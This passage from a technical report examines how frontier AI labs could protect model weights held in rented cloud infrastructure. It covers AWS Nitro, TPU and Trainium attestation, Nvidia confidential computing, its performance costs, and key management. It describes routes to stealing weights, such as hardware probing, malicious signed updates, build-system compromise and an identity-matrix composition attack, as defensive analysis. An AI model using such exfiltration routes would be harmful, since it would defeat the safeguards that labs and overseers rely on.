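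A company that has physical possession of the machines can attack their hardware. Researchers have broken into the protected areas of commercial processors, but attacks range from an afternoon's work to projects that fail, and engineers can make an attack impractical without making it impossible. Some hardware security modules erase their keys when someone opens the case, and accelerators could do the same. Erasure would disrupt a lab little, since it could send the key again once an inspector had cleared the machine, although false alarms would interrupt work. Google's motherboards already signal when someone inserts or removes a component.

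When the operator is the suspect, a chip that destroys its own key offers better protection than an alarm, because the alarm usually goes to the operator, while destroying the key requires no one's cooperation.

The risk of being caught also deters people. For a cloud provider, theft would endanger a business worth far more than one model. A state, however, can deny responsibility if an employee it recruited is caught, and attackers in RAND's top category, OC5, may spend up to $1 billion on one operation. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, aims only to make an attack by a machine's owner no longer "economically or logically viable", and Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt this definition. An attack that isn't viable against a hospital's records might be worth the money against weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce.

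Attestation doesn't show who is standing next to a machine. Apple partly addresses this on Google Cloud by keeping an append-only ledger of every machine in its fleet there. If Apple trusts only machines in the ledger, a thief can't take apart a similar chip elsewhere and use its key to pose as part of the fleet. But the ledger can't show whether someone is probing a machine that belongs in it. A lab could learn more by putting its own guards and cameras in the room, but it would then no longer be a remote tenant.

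The argument still holds after these tests as a claim about what is possible, but it does not establish how many people would have to cooperate to steal the weights, which engineers can change. Anderson and colleagues concluded that Google's Private AI Compute gives users a high level of protection from malicious insiders, because no single employee could get past the scheduler, the key store and the chips. They found that only Google "as a whole organization" could decide to expose the data. Ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the review, but they did not visit the sites or assess the AMD protections that many of the servers depend on.

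A host that could steal the weights only if the whole company decided to is much safer than one where a single administrator could do it, but it may still not be safe enough against a state. Stark and Wilkie point out that a government can use the law to compel a provider, which does not require any employee to betray the company.

### When the operator also designs the chip

A cloud operator and a hardware vendor jointly build most confidential computing products, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). This division helps protect the tenant. If a lab rents Nvidia chips from Amazon, Amazon has the chips but Nvidia holds the keys used to certify them. An Amazon team that wanted the weights would have to defeat Nvidia's design or get help from inside Nvidia.

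Google and Amazon also rent out accelerators they design themselves, Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium. For each of these chips, the same company designs the circuits, installs the secret keys, writes the firmware and employs the technicians. That company could sign a false statement that a machine was running the lab's code, and the lab would find the signature valid when it checked.

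Using one company for everything gives the lab fewer companies to worry about. A lab that runs Nvidia chips in Amazon's building can lose its weights through a failure at either firm, while a lab that uses Amazon's Trainium chips is exposed only to failures at Amazon. But Amazon could cheat more easily with its own chips, because it would need only a few people with access to the right keys, whereas with Nvidia's it would need a successful attack on the hardware. A lab that worries about its host should therefore prefer chips made by another company.

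Google extended its security hardware to TPUs starting with the sixth generation, and it claims privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE". A Titan chip anchors the attestation, which covers the software from the first code that anyone can change up to the operating system. But Google describes this attestation as "internal-facing". A Google service compares the measurements with Google's own reference values, then gives approved servers a secret key that identifies them to users' devices.

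Outsiders can check only part of Google's system. Google publishes fingerprints of the application programs before it puts them into service, and NCC Group has reviewed parts of the design. Google said in November 2025 that a later release would let experts inspect the attestation evidence. The system protects the data of people who use Google's AI, and the brief doesn't describe an equivalent for a company that rents TPUs and wants to hide its weights from Google.

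**Amazon's Trainium.** In April 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, wrote that Amazon employees had no way to access data that customers send to an accelerator, including Trainium. At the time, its sealed enclaves ran only on ordinary processors. AWS planned to extend the protection to its next chip, Trainium2, and to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so that a customer could verify an application and then load encrypted weights into the accelerator. Wilson's 2026 list of Nitro milestones does not include this extension, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't arrived.

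AWS (2025) announced a related feature, attestation for its virtual servers, including those with AI chips. According to AWS's documentation, *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer builds a software image and records its measurements. When a server starts from the image, Amazon's security hardware signs a report of what is running. The customer can compare this report with the recorded measurements independently, or have Amazon's key service do so and release a key only if they match.

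This is more than Google offers for Private AI Compute, because the tenant decides what counts as correct and can check it. But the documentation covers the server's startup process, drivers and software, and does not mention measurements of the accelerator or its firmware, even though the weights on a Trainium server spend most of their time in the accelerator's memory. A lab also has to trust Amazon's signature on the report, so the report is good evidence that a hacker or the lab's own careless administrators haven't altered the server, but poor evidence that Amazon hasn't.

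Apple avoided the same dependence on Google by using Nvidia accelerators instead of TPUs, with Intel processors and Google's Titan chip as an additional check. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple requires evidence from at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Forging that evidence should therefore take a failure at more than one company. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026. It also designed them to protect users' requests, which are much smaller than a frontier model's weights and far less valuable to a single thief.

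InfoQ (2026) reported that Google has also brought in DigiCert, a company that issues digital certificates, to verify attestations as a third party. An independent verifier can catch a host that misreports the result of a check, but not a chip that reports false measurements in the first place. A lab that rents TPUs or Trainium could ask for an independent verifier and for a second vendor's security chip on the board, which could attest to how the server started. Even with both, only Google or Amazon could vouch for what happens inside the accelerator.

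## Can a cloud provider lock out its own staff?

Amazon claims that no employee, however senior, can read what a customer is running on its servers. The claim rests on the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath every type of virtual server that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has launched since early 2018. If the claim is true, a spy who recruited an AWS administrator would still not get the weights. The system would offer less protection against Amazon's executives, because they decide what software the servers run.

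### How the Nitro System works

On a conventional cloud server, administrators log in to the provider's management software to fix faults, and those with full privileges can usually access every customer's memory. Amazon designed Nitro to work without such logins.

Nitro has three components. Nitro Cards, which are separate hardware with their own software, handle storage and networking and control the server from outside its main processor. The Nitro Security Chip checks the server's firmware at startup and blocks unauthorized changes to it. The Nitro Hypervisor only allocates memory and processor time. It has no command line and accepts no remote logins. Customers who rent a whole server without the hypervisor still depend on the cards and the chip.

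Amazon's staff maintain the servers through a fixed set of commands. An operator first obtains a short-lived token that specifies which machines they may act on. The server checks the operator's authority, carries out the command and logs it. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System*, a review Amazon commissioned from NCC Group, say the design prevents operators from reading customers' data, running arbitrary code, patching one machine differently from the rest, moving a customer's data elsewhere, or overriding the protections in an emergency. Quotas limit how many machines one operator can affect in a given period, so a malicious operator could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

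Nitro components also never open a connection themselves during normal operation, according to AWS's *Passive communications design*. They wait for a command, check it and return the result. An intruder who took over a component would therefore find it harder to send data out unnoticed.

The design makes subtle server faults harder for Amazon to diagnose. Engineers can't inspect the faulty server in place, so AWS has to reproduce the problem on separate test hardware with the customer's help. This is mild evidence that the restriction is real, since Amazon's own engineers have good reason to want a way around it.

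Nitro's restrictions apply to Amazon's staff, not to the customer's administrators. A lab can shut out its own administrators too by building a locked-down software image, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes. Otherwise, an attacker who steals an administrator's credentials can log in as that administrator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this kind of lock-out usually leaves the provider's control plane in place. A provider employee who could use the control plane to grant himself the lab's permissions wouldn't need to break into the server.

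### Google and Microsoft

Google and Microsoft rely more on the processor than Amazon does. Their closest counterparts to Nitro, Google's Confidential VMs and Azure Confidential VMs, use Intel and AMD memory encryption to keep customers' data from the hypervisor and its administrators. The evidence for this protection comes from a chip maker that doesn't run the data center. But the customer has to choose this type of machine, while Amazon's restrictions apply to every Nitro server without any change to the customer's code.

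For other machines, Google and Microsoft sell an approval step (Access Approval and Customer Lockbox, respectively) that lets a customer refuse a support engineer's request to see its data. This is weaker than the protection Amazon claims, because the engineer can see the data if the customer agrees. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite only Nitro as a system designed to prevent operator access entirely, but Anthropic is a large Amazon customer.

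### What NCC Group reviewed

Amazon hired NCC Group in late 2022 to assess seven claims about Nitro. Four are that Amazon's employees cannot log in to a host, reach customer content through an administrative command, read content on a server's own disks or on encrypted network disks, or read encrypted network traffic. The other three are that every administrative command requires authorization, that Amazon logs every use of these commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorized deployment service. Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven.

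They reached this conclusion by interviewing Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and viewing internal documents on an Amazon computer system without taking copies. They did no hands-on testing and did not examine the code of particular components in depth, so they could not confirm that Amazon had built what it described. Their review provides good evidence about the design but weak evidence about the machines in Amazon's data centers.

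The review was also narrow. It covered the administrative commands, the people who could use them, and the process for developing and releasing Nitro software, but not the hypervisor, the Nitro Cards and their firmware, the wider control plane of Amazon's server rental service, or the physical security of the data centers. It therefore can't show whether someone tampered with a card before Amazon installed it, or whether a technician could get the weights out of a running server. A lab that rents a server without the hypervisor still depends on the cards, which NCC Group did not assess.

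Redford and Kuan also argue that Amazon and its employees have no business reason to want access to customers' data. The argument is reasonable for a retailer's sales records, but less so for a frontier model, which competes with Amazon's own Nova models. It also offers little reassurance about employees whom a state pays or threatens.

The report covers Nitro as Amazon presented it in early 2023. Redford and Kuan say it gives no assurance about later technical changes or departures from policy, whether voluntary or forced on Amazon. Wilson's 2026 presentation of Nitro listed four items under independent validation, and only the 2023 review came from outside Amazon.

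### What Amazon promises in its contract

AWS states in its service terms that its personnel "do not have access to Your Content" on Nitro servers and have no technical means to read, copy or extract it. This commitment covers content on attached disks only if they are encrypted.

The terms are looser for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. AWS says it will not access a model that a customer has customized there, except as necessary to run the service or to comply with the law or a binding government order. The Nitro clause has no such exception, perhaps because Amazon believes it would have nothing to hand over. But the Nitro clause describes what Amazon's staff can do today, and includes no promise that Amazon will never create a means of access or that it would resist an order to create one.

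Large labs probably negotiate their own contracts, which may include stronger protections. But a contract mainly deters the company that signs it. A lab could sue Amazon after a theft, but it could not recover the stolen copy.

### A rogue employee and a hostile company

Nitro servers run only software that Amazon has signed. This prevents an employee from installing their own software, but Amazon as a company can install whatever it wants. In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori says customers benefit because Amazon can update its systems in the background without affecting them, but customers would be just as unlikely to notice an update that removed the protections.

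| Who acts | What they would do | Does Nitro's design stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| One administrator | Log in to a server, or use a command to read its memory | Yes, if Amazon built it as described |
| One Nitro developer | Hide malicious code in an update | Probably, because other people and systems must approve the release |
| One technician | Attack the hardware by hand | Unknown; NCC Group did not assess this |
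| Several employees working for a state | Write, approve and release a malicious update together | Not certainly; it depends on how many people they need |
| Hackers inside Amazon's software build systems | Insert code before Amazon signs the update | Not certainly |
| Amazon's executives | Order a malicious update and have it signed normally | No |
| A government with legal power over Amazon | Require Amazon to do the same | No |

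Redford and Kuan judged that nobody could insert unauthorized functions into Nitro, even with an operator's or developer's access. That conclusion concerns people working against Amazon's procedures. Executives could change the procedures, or give engineers a plausible reason for a malicious update. They might still struggle to keep the update secret, because Nitro's rules forbid a special patch for one machine. Unless the company dropped that rule too, the update would have to go to many servers, where more engineers might notice it.

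A state doesn't need the company's consent if it can get into the process that produces the updates. In 2020, Russian intelligence officers tampered with the build system of SolarWinds, an American software company, which then unknowingly signed the altered software and sent it to thousands of customers. Amazon's defenses are probably much better than those of SolarWinds, but an OC5 attacker could have a thousand people and several years to get past them.

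A legal order could make the whole company cooperate. If Amazon tells a government that it has no way to read a customer's data, the government might order it to create one. In 2016, a US court ordered Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on one iPhone. Apple refused, and the government withdrew its request after the FBI found another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. For an American lab that fears a foreign state, the order would probably come from a country where its provider has data centers. The lab can reduce this risk by keeping its weights out of those countries, but its service there would be slower.

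### What a tenant could check

A lab can't inspect the machines or the logs of administrative commands, and a server with weakened protections would behave like any other. Amazon's attestation can't rule this out either, because it measures the software image the customer built, not the Nitro software beneath it. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) advises developers who use Amazon's TEEs, the sealed areas of its servers, to treat AWS as "a centralized point of trust".

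**Published firmware measurements** would close part of this gap. Amazon would publish a fingerprint of every version of the hypervisor and the card firmware, and the security chip would include the running version's fingerprint in its signed reports. A lab could then refuse to send its key to a server running an unknown version. Without the source code, however, the lab could not tell from the fingerprint what an approved version does, as is also the case on Google's A3 machines.

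A **transparency log** would make a secret version of the firmware harder to use. It is a public list in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the earlier ones, so nobody could alter or remove an old entry unnoticed. If the lab's software accepted only firmware in the log, Amazon could not put a special version on the lab's servers without leaving public evidence. Independent parties would have to keep copies of the log so that Amazon couldn't show the lab a different list from everyone else's. A log would not prevent a theft completed before anyone examined the new version, but the evidence could deter executives and would also be a problem for a government that wanted to keep its order secret. Apple and Google already publish software or fingerprints for their private AI services, so the method works at scale.

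Amazon has put more effort into formal proofs. The machine-checked proof that Wilson described covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon released in June 2026. This small program sits beneath the rest of the hypervisor and controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. Saidi explains in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the rest of the hypervisor can reach a customer's memory only by sending this program a request. AWS (2026) had earlier proved properties of the firmware that starts a Nitro server and of the component that receives administrative commands. The proof about that component matters more directly for locking out staff.

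The proofs cover only the requests that start, run and stop a virtual machine, though Amazon plans to extend them to other parts of the engine. They also assume that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, so they would not catch a compromised compiler like the one Thompson used to hide his password. The engine runs only on servers with Graviton5, Amazon's newest processor, so a lab whose accelerators sit in other servers cannot benefit from it yet.

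Proofs also can't ensure that Amazon installs the proven program. A lab would need to build the program from the code that Amazon plans to open for review, then check that its fingerprint matches the one in a signed report from the lab's own servers. Together with a public log, this would let the lab detect an unproven version before sending its key. The check works only if the chip that signs the report is trustworthy, and on Nitro servers Amazon designs that chip too.

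A broader outside review would take less engineering. Amazon could give reviewers the source code of the hypervisor and the cards, and let them test production servers and examine the wider control plane. NCC Group's review of Google's Private AI Compute took 100 person-days, and a review of that size would be a small expense for Amazon or a frontier lab. A lab that spends billions of dollars on Amazon's machines could make such a review a condition of its next contract.

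## How does confidential computing hide weights from the operator?

A lab that relies on Nitro has to trust that Amazon runs the software it says it runs. Confidential computing instead assumes that the operator is an attacker who controls the server, the network and the storage. Only the TEE, a sealed area of the hardware, should hold decrypted weights, so their protection depends on the companies that make the chips and on the code that runs inside the TEE.

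### From storage to the accelerator

A TEE can be as small as one program or as large as a whole virtual machine. The hardware keeps the host's operating system out of the TEE's memory. It also switches off debugging tools, which would otherwise let an administrator pause the program and read what it holds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how encrypted weights get into a TEE and become usable there:

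1. The lab encrypts the weights with a data key, puts the files in the provider's storage, and leaves the key with a key service.
2. The server starts the TEE and measures its code. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit.
3. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report containing the measurements and the public key.
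4. The key service checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of the code the lab has approved.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the data key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The operator's network carries the message, but only the TEE has the private key that opens it.
6. The TEE copies in the encrypted weights, decrypts them and passes them to the accelerators.
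7. The accelerators hold the decrypted weights in their own memory and run the model.

The measurements have to cover everything that starts before the lab's program, since malicious startup code could tamper with what comes after it. In a measured boot, each component measures the next one before handing over control, and adds the result to a register that software cannot overwrite. The register changes only by this rule:

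new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

The final value therefore depends on every component and on their order. Malicious code that starts halfway through can't remove the trace it has already left. The lab can also send a random number for the hardware to include in the signed report, which stops the operator from reusing a report made before it altered the machine.

Attestation measures code when it starts, so the measurements stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in that code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also warn that an attacker could load a retired version with a known flaw, as with old firmware, so the lab has to withdraw approval from every version it stops using.

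Accelerators need the same protections as processors. Nvidia describes a GPU that verifies and measures its own firmware at startup, opens an encrypted session with its driver, which runs inside the processor's TEE, and signs its own attestation report. A lab using such a system should check the reports from both chips before sending a key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, because the operator can read and reverse-engineer the program file. One loader could serve many models and would seldom need to change. The loader receives the weights and the user's request, runs the model, and communicates with the outside only through one narrow channel to the host. It must never send the weights out through that channel, because hardware isolation would not stop it from doing so.

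### Accelerators with and without their own TEE

Processors had TEEs before accelerators did, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out two designs for bringing an accelerator inside the protected area.

In the native design, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and attestation. In one version, only the accelerator gets the decryption key. The processor passes along encrypted files it cannot read, so the host doesn't need a TEE. In the other version, which Nvidia's chips use, the processor and the accelerator each have a TEE. The processor's TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the accelerator, and sends them over.

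In the bridged design, the processor's TEE is extended to include the accelerator, which either has no such features or has features the lab doesn't use. Hardware in the processor or hypervisor can ensure that only the TEE can access the accelerator. Alternatively, the whole virtual machine can be the TEE, with the accelerator attached to it. That is simpler, but it puts a complete operating system and all its services inside the protected area.

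| Design | Where decrypted weights exist | Whom the lab must trust | How the weights could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native, accelerator only | Accelerator | Accelerator maker | A flaw in the accelerator or its firmware |
| Native, two TEEs | Processor and accelerator | Processor maker and accelerator maker | A flaw in either chip, or in the software in the processor's TEE |
| Bridged | Processor, accelerator and the connection between them | Both chip makers, and whoever can reach the connection | Any of the above, or a tap on the connection |

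Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the bridged design "not airtight" because the weights travel unencrypted from processor to accelerator. It would stop a remote administrator, but an on-site technician with the right equipment could record the traffic. A lab can run the bridged design on chips that lack confidential computing, which matters because much of Anthropic's computing runs on Amazon's Trainium. Amazon's documented attestation covers only the host, so a lab that used it to protect weights on Trainium would have something close to the bridged design.

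### RAND's three conditions

RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for models that need SL4 or SL5, but with conditions. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic restate them, the TEE must include protections against physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must be generated and stored inside it, and the code it runs must be specified in advance, audited and signed.

Commercial chips do worst on physical attack, which their makers mostly exclude from what they promise to stop.

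In the seven steps above, an outside service holds the data key, and whoever controls that service can decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's condition on keys in effect requires the key service itself to run inside a TEE. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key would exist only in the memory of running programs. If all of those programs stopped at once, the lab would lose the key and could no longer decrypt that copy of the weights.

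The condition also raises the question of who else has a copy of the weights. A lab that trains a model normally has unencrypted weights on its own systems before it prepares them for the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that for models at SL4 or SL5, the lab may want to keep the weights unreadable even to its own staff from the start of training. It could train inside a TEE, or harden the training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted files once it has an encrypted copy.

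The audit has to show that the code uses the weights only for the AI workload. That is feasible for a small loader, but the loader depends on a Linux kernel, a container system, code libraries such as PyTorch and the accelerator's driver. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a flaw in any of these a danger to the weights, and they advise starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries the loader needs. Labs also have a strong incentive to keep changing their inference code, because small speed gains save a lot of money. Auditing only the loader doesn't really meet the requirement, but a lab that audits every change will fall behind on speed.

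### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia has sold three generations of chips with confidential computing, each of which protects more of the system.

Hopper, the generation of the H100, brought the two-TEE design to a widely used accelerator. Data travels encrypted between the processor and the GPU, and firewalls in the GPU block the host from accessing its memory. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe for servers with eight H100s working together. It protects PCIe, the standard connection between a processor and the devices in a server, but the faster links between GPUs were not protected until the next generation. Nvidia lists Intel and AMD processors among the supported hosts.

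Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200, encrypt those links too, so a lab can split a model across a server's eight GPUs without exposing it to a wiretap.

VentureBeat described the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newest accelerators, as encrypting every connection in the rack, and named AMD's Helios as an alternative built on open standards. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises a feature called Confidential Bare Metal to frontier model builders that want to run their models on other companies' infrastructure. "Bare metal" normally means that the customer's software runs directly on the server, without the provider's hypervisor beneath it, which would suit a lab that rents whole racks. These descriptions come from a trade publication and a sales page, so they are better evidence of what Nvidia intends than of how well the protections would resist an attacker.

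Outsiders have had trouble checking even the older generations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The researchers had to work out how the parts fit together before they could analyze them. Customers can turn the protection on without changing their applications, which helps adoption, but they then know little about how it works.

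### What the protection costs

The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai. They ran the same jobs with the protection on and off, using one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors with TDX, Intel's TEE technology. They tested only speed and assumed the protection was secure.

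| Model | GPUs | Workload | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | Serving 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34 to 39% fewer tokens per second |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | Serving up to 32 requests at once, modified software | Under 1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super, 120 billion weights | 1 | Serving 16 to 64 requests at once | 2 to 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 4 | Serving 32 requests, 2,048-token answers | 1.5% |
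| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | The same, but 256-token answers | 14% |
| In-house model, 41 billion weights | 8 | Training | 13% more time per step |
| The same model, in a lower-precision number format | 8 | Training | 24% more time per step |

The accelerators do their arithmetic as fast as before and use no more power. The overhead comes from communication, and Asad and Grunseid trace it to two places.

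One cause of the slowdown is the channel between processor and GPU. To run a model, the processor tells the GPU to start a series of small programs called kernels. Starting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. vLLM, a popular serving program, issues about 185 such commands per round of tokens, so the protection added about 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5. Engineers can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence in advance and starting it with a single command. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent. The large loss for Qwen3-8B had a related cause. With protection on, the GPU sat idle while each new token traveled back to the processor, until a software change let it keep working.

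Encrypting the links between GPUs also slows the model. Operations in which all the GPUs combine their results ran about 10 percent slower, and the delay on small messages roughly quadrupled, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Software can't remove this slowdown, though using fewer GPUs per model reduces it. Reading a prompt requires more traffic between GPUs than writing an answer does, so requests with long prompts and short answers slow down the most.

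Loading a model is also slower. Filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 normally takes about 4 seconds, but would take 18 to 52 seconds over the encrypted connection, depending on which measurement of that connection one uses. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for days, but it matters more when a server switches between models. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study of Hopper chips in which unprotected systems swapped models faster, and another that identified traffic between processor and GPU as an important source of delay.

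Asad and Grunseid presumably have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown. So does the chip maker, Nvidia, whose *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* claims 98 percent of normal performance. But Asad and Grunseid's paired tests are a sound method, and they also published unflattering results. For serving a model with well-tuned software, a slowdown of a few percent seems credible.

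The financial cost is small for serving and large for training. Downing's figures imply that Anthropic spent less than $3 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and nearly $6 billion or more on research and development. Making up a 3 percent loss in serving would cost at most about $90 million, while making up a 12 percent loss in research and development would cost around $700 million. The second estimate is rough because it wrongly treats all research computing as training on protected Nvidia chips. Engineers would also lose some of the tools they use to find out why a training run is slow, because Nvidia disables detailed GPU timing and profiling in confidential mode to prevent data leaks.

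### Where Blackwell falls short of SL5

The SL5 Standard requires that weights stay protected from a compromised host, which Blackwell can't ensure by itself. Thiergart and colleagues note that it relies on the processor's TEE to isolate its memory and verify the code it runs. A lab that rents Blackwell GPUs with Intel processors therefore needs both Intel's and Nvidia's protections to hold. An attacker who breaks into the processor's TEE can act as the GPU's legitimate controller without finding any flaw in the GPU. Intel and AMD have spent years fixing vulnerabilities in their TEEs.

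Even if the accelerator checked every kernel's signature itself, it would still be vulnerable to what Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to produce a result that nobody permitted. Suppose an attacker controls the software that issues commands to the GPU, and the GPU runs only kernels that the lab has signed. Those kernels must include matrix multiplication. If the attacker multiplies a table of weights W by the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the result is W. The GPU puts this copy of the weights where it normally puts its results, and another permitted operation sends it to the host. A signature check would not detect the attack because every kernel is genuine. Thiergart and colleagues say that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this.

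### Ascend-CC and fused kernels

One remedy they consider promising is to make the accelerator check the whole sequence of operations. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *Ascend-CC*, built a prototype on the Ascend 910A, an accelerator made by Huawei, where most of them worked. The host's processor needs no TEE and the lab doesn't have to trust it at all. The design depends on doing things in a fixed order:

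1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the kernels, and creates an authentication code for the approved sequence of kernels. Nobody can forge the code without a secret key that the owner shares with the accelerator.
2. The host loads the encrypted files and writes a list of tasks for the accelerator.
3. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator's firmware cuts off the host's access to the memory that holds the model, the data and the task list.
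4. The firmware checks the task list and the kernels against the authentication codes, and stops if anything differs.
5. Only then does the accelerator decrypt the weights and run the model.
6. The accelerator encrypts the output before it lets the host read that part of memory again.

If an attacker added the multiplication by the identity matrix, the sequence would change and the check in step 4 would fail while the weights were still encrypted. The attacker also can't change the tasks after passing the check, because the firmware locks the memory before it checks the list.

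Dhar and colleagues changed the accelerator's firmware and supporting software but not its hardware, and measured little loss of speed. With Meta's Llama models of 7 to 13 billion weights, the protection generally added less than 0.1 percent to response time. A tiny model, GPT-Neo, took 16 percent longer on 50-token inputs but only 0.9 percent longer on 2,000-token inputs, because encryption's fixed overhead is a smaller share of a longer computation. They ran one request at a time, and say the slowdown increases slightly with more at once.

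The prototype falls far short of what a frontier lab needs. The chip had 32 gigabytes of memory, too little for a model with 70 billion weights, and the tests used no links between chips. The security analysis was informal and left out side channels, which are signals such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing. The lab would still have to trust the accelerator's maker, and an American lab is very unlikely to put its best model on Huawei chips. Dhar and colleagues argue that the design would carry over to GPUs and Google's TPUs, but only the companies that write those chips' firmware could add it. An earlier design for accelerators from the British company Graphcore also excluded the host. According to Dhar and colleagues, it needed extensive hardware changes and couldn't support the interactive way developers normally use AI software.

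The other remedy is for a lab to merge many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, and verify that none of them leaks the weights, alone or in any combination with the others. If a single kernel took in a request and returned only the next token, an attacker would have no separate multiplication to misuse. Thiergart and colleagues point out that a lab could adopt this remedy without a chip maker's help, though the software would be more complicated.

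Fused kernels would also reduce the number of commands from the processor, which cause much of the slowdown on a single GPU. But ordinary serving software is still far from this. Asad and Grunseid counted 185 commands per round from a program that already bundles its operations but has to split the bundle at every attention layer, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. On Blackwell, something still has to ensure that the GPU runs only the fused kernels. That check depends on the processor's TEE, so an attacker who had broken the TEE could presumably load their own kernel. Fused kernels therefore seem to address composition attacks without reducing the dependence on Intel or AMD.

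Both remedies suit inference best, because a finished model repeats nearly the same sequence of operations for every request. Researchers who study a model's internals constantly want to run new operations and copy out intermediate results, and that copying is hard to distinguish from theft. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether either approach is feasible for training, fine-tuning and interpretability work.

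### A few chips and many thousands

Nearly all the favorable measurements involve chips inside a single server. The eight B200s that Asad and Grunseid tested have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total. The 2-terabyte model from the earlier bandwidth-cap example would not fit, so a lab would have to spread it over at least two servers or use a larger unit, such as a Rubin rack.

Blackwell's protection slows communication much more between servers than within one. GPUs in different servers normally exchange data through their network cards without involving the processors, a technique called RDMA. Confidential mode blocks the direct path from the GPU to the network card, so data has to travel from the GPU to its own processor, across the network to the other processor, and then to the other GPU. On the way it passes through the encrypted connection, which carries at most about 10 gigabytes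 per second, compared with about 50 without protection. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the effect on a job that spans several servers. They note that this restriction also complicates a common way of serving large models, in which one group of GPUs reads the prompts and another writes the answers.

Training a frontier model suffers most from a slow network, because thousands of servers each process part of the data and have to combine their results at every step. The 11 to 13 percent overhead that Asad and Grunseid found for training in a standard number format applies within one server, and the overhead across a cluster would be higher. A new standard called TDISP may help by letting a processor's TEE include the GPU and the network card directly, so that data could move between servers on the fast path and remain protected. TDISP needs hardware and driver support, which the system Asad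 and Grunseid tested in 2026 did not yet have.

Attestation also takes more work in a large cluster. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to authenticate one another before they exchange data, without relying on the host. In a cluster where hardware fails every day, each replacement chip would have to be authenticated before it joined the run. A lab would be tempted to loosen checks it found too slow, but a technician who replaces chips all day is well placed to install one that has been tampered with.

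By late 2026, confidential inference on a modest number of chips was a commercial product. Google offers it on its A3 machines, Apple's AI service uses it, and Nvidia's *Confidential Compute* page lists a September 2026 article on using it in production AI services. Asad and Grunseid demonstrated it with models of up to 397 billion weights. The 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes a reference design for inference only, and doesn't say whether Anthropic has built such a system for Claude.

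Confidential training is much less mature than confidential inference. The published test used models of about 40 billion weights on eight GPUs, a tiny fraction of the computing power at a campus like New Carlisle, and Amazon has not documented a comparable protection for the Trainium chips there. A lab could use confidential inference everywhere it serves customers and still have decrypted weights in its training cluster's memory, along with saved checkpoints. An attacker who could choose would target the training cluster, because it would hold the newest model before its release.

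## What does a lab gain by holding the encryption keys itself?

Confidential computing keeps the operator from reading the weights only if the operator can't get the key that decrypts the stored files. The cloud provider can hold that key for the lab, the lab can hold it, or the two can share control.

Labs usually need two keys for this, an arrangement called envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key. The lab stores the encrypted data key beside the encrypted weights. To read the weights, a machine sends the encrypted data key to a key service, which decrypts it with the wrapping key. A well-built key service never releases the wrapping key, so an attacker's best route is to get permission to use the service.

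### Four places to keep the key

With **provider-managed keys**, the provider creates and stores the wrapping key and uses it whenever an authorized account reads a file. The lab doesn't have to run anything itself, but it has almost no control over the key.

A lab can instead create **its own key in the provider's key service** and write the policy that controls who may use it. The key still sits in hardware that the provider owns and manages. The policy can require attestation, and AWS publishes a sample policy that lets only sealed environments use the key, and only if their measurements match the customer's list. A lab can also upload a key it made itself, but this mostly helps it satisfy auditors, because the provider then has the key too.

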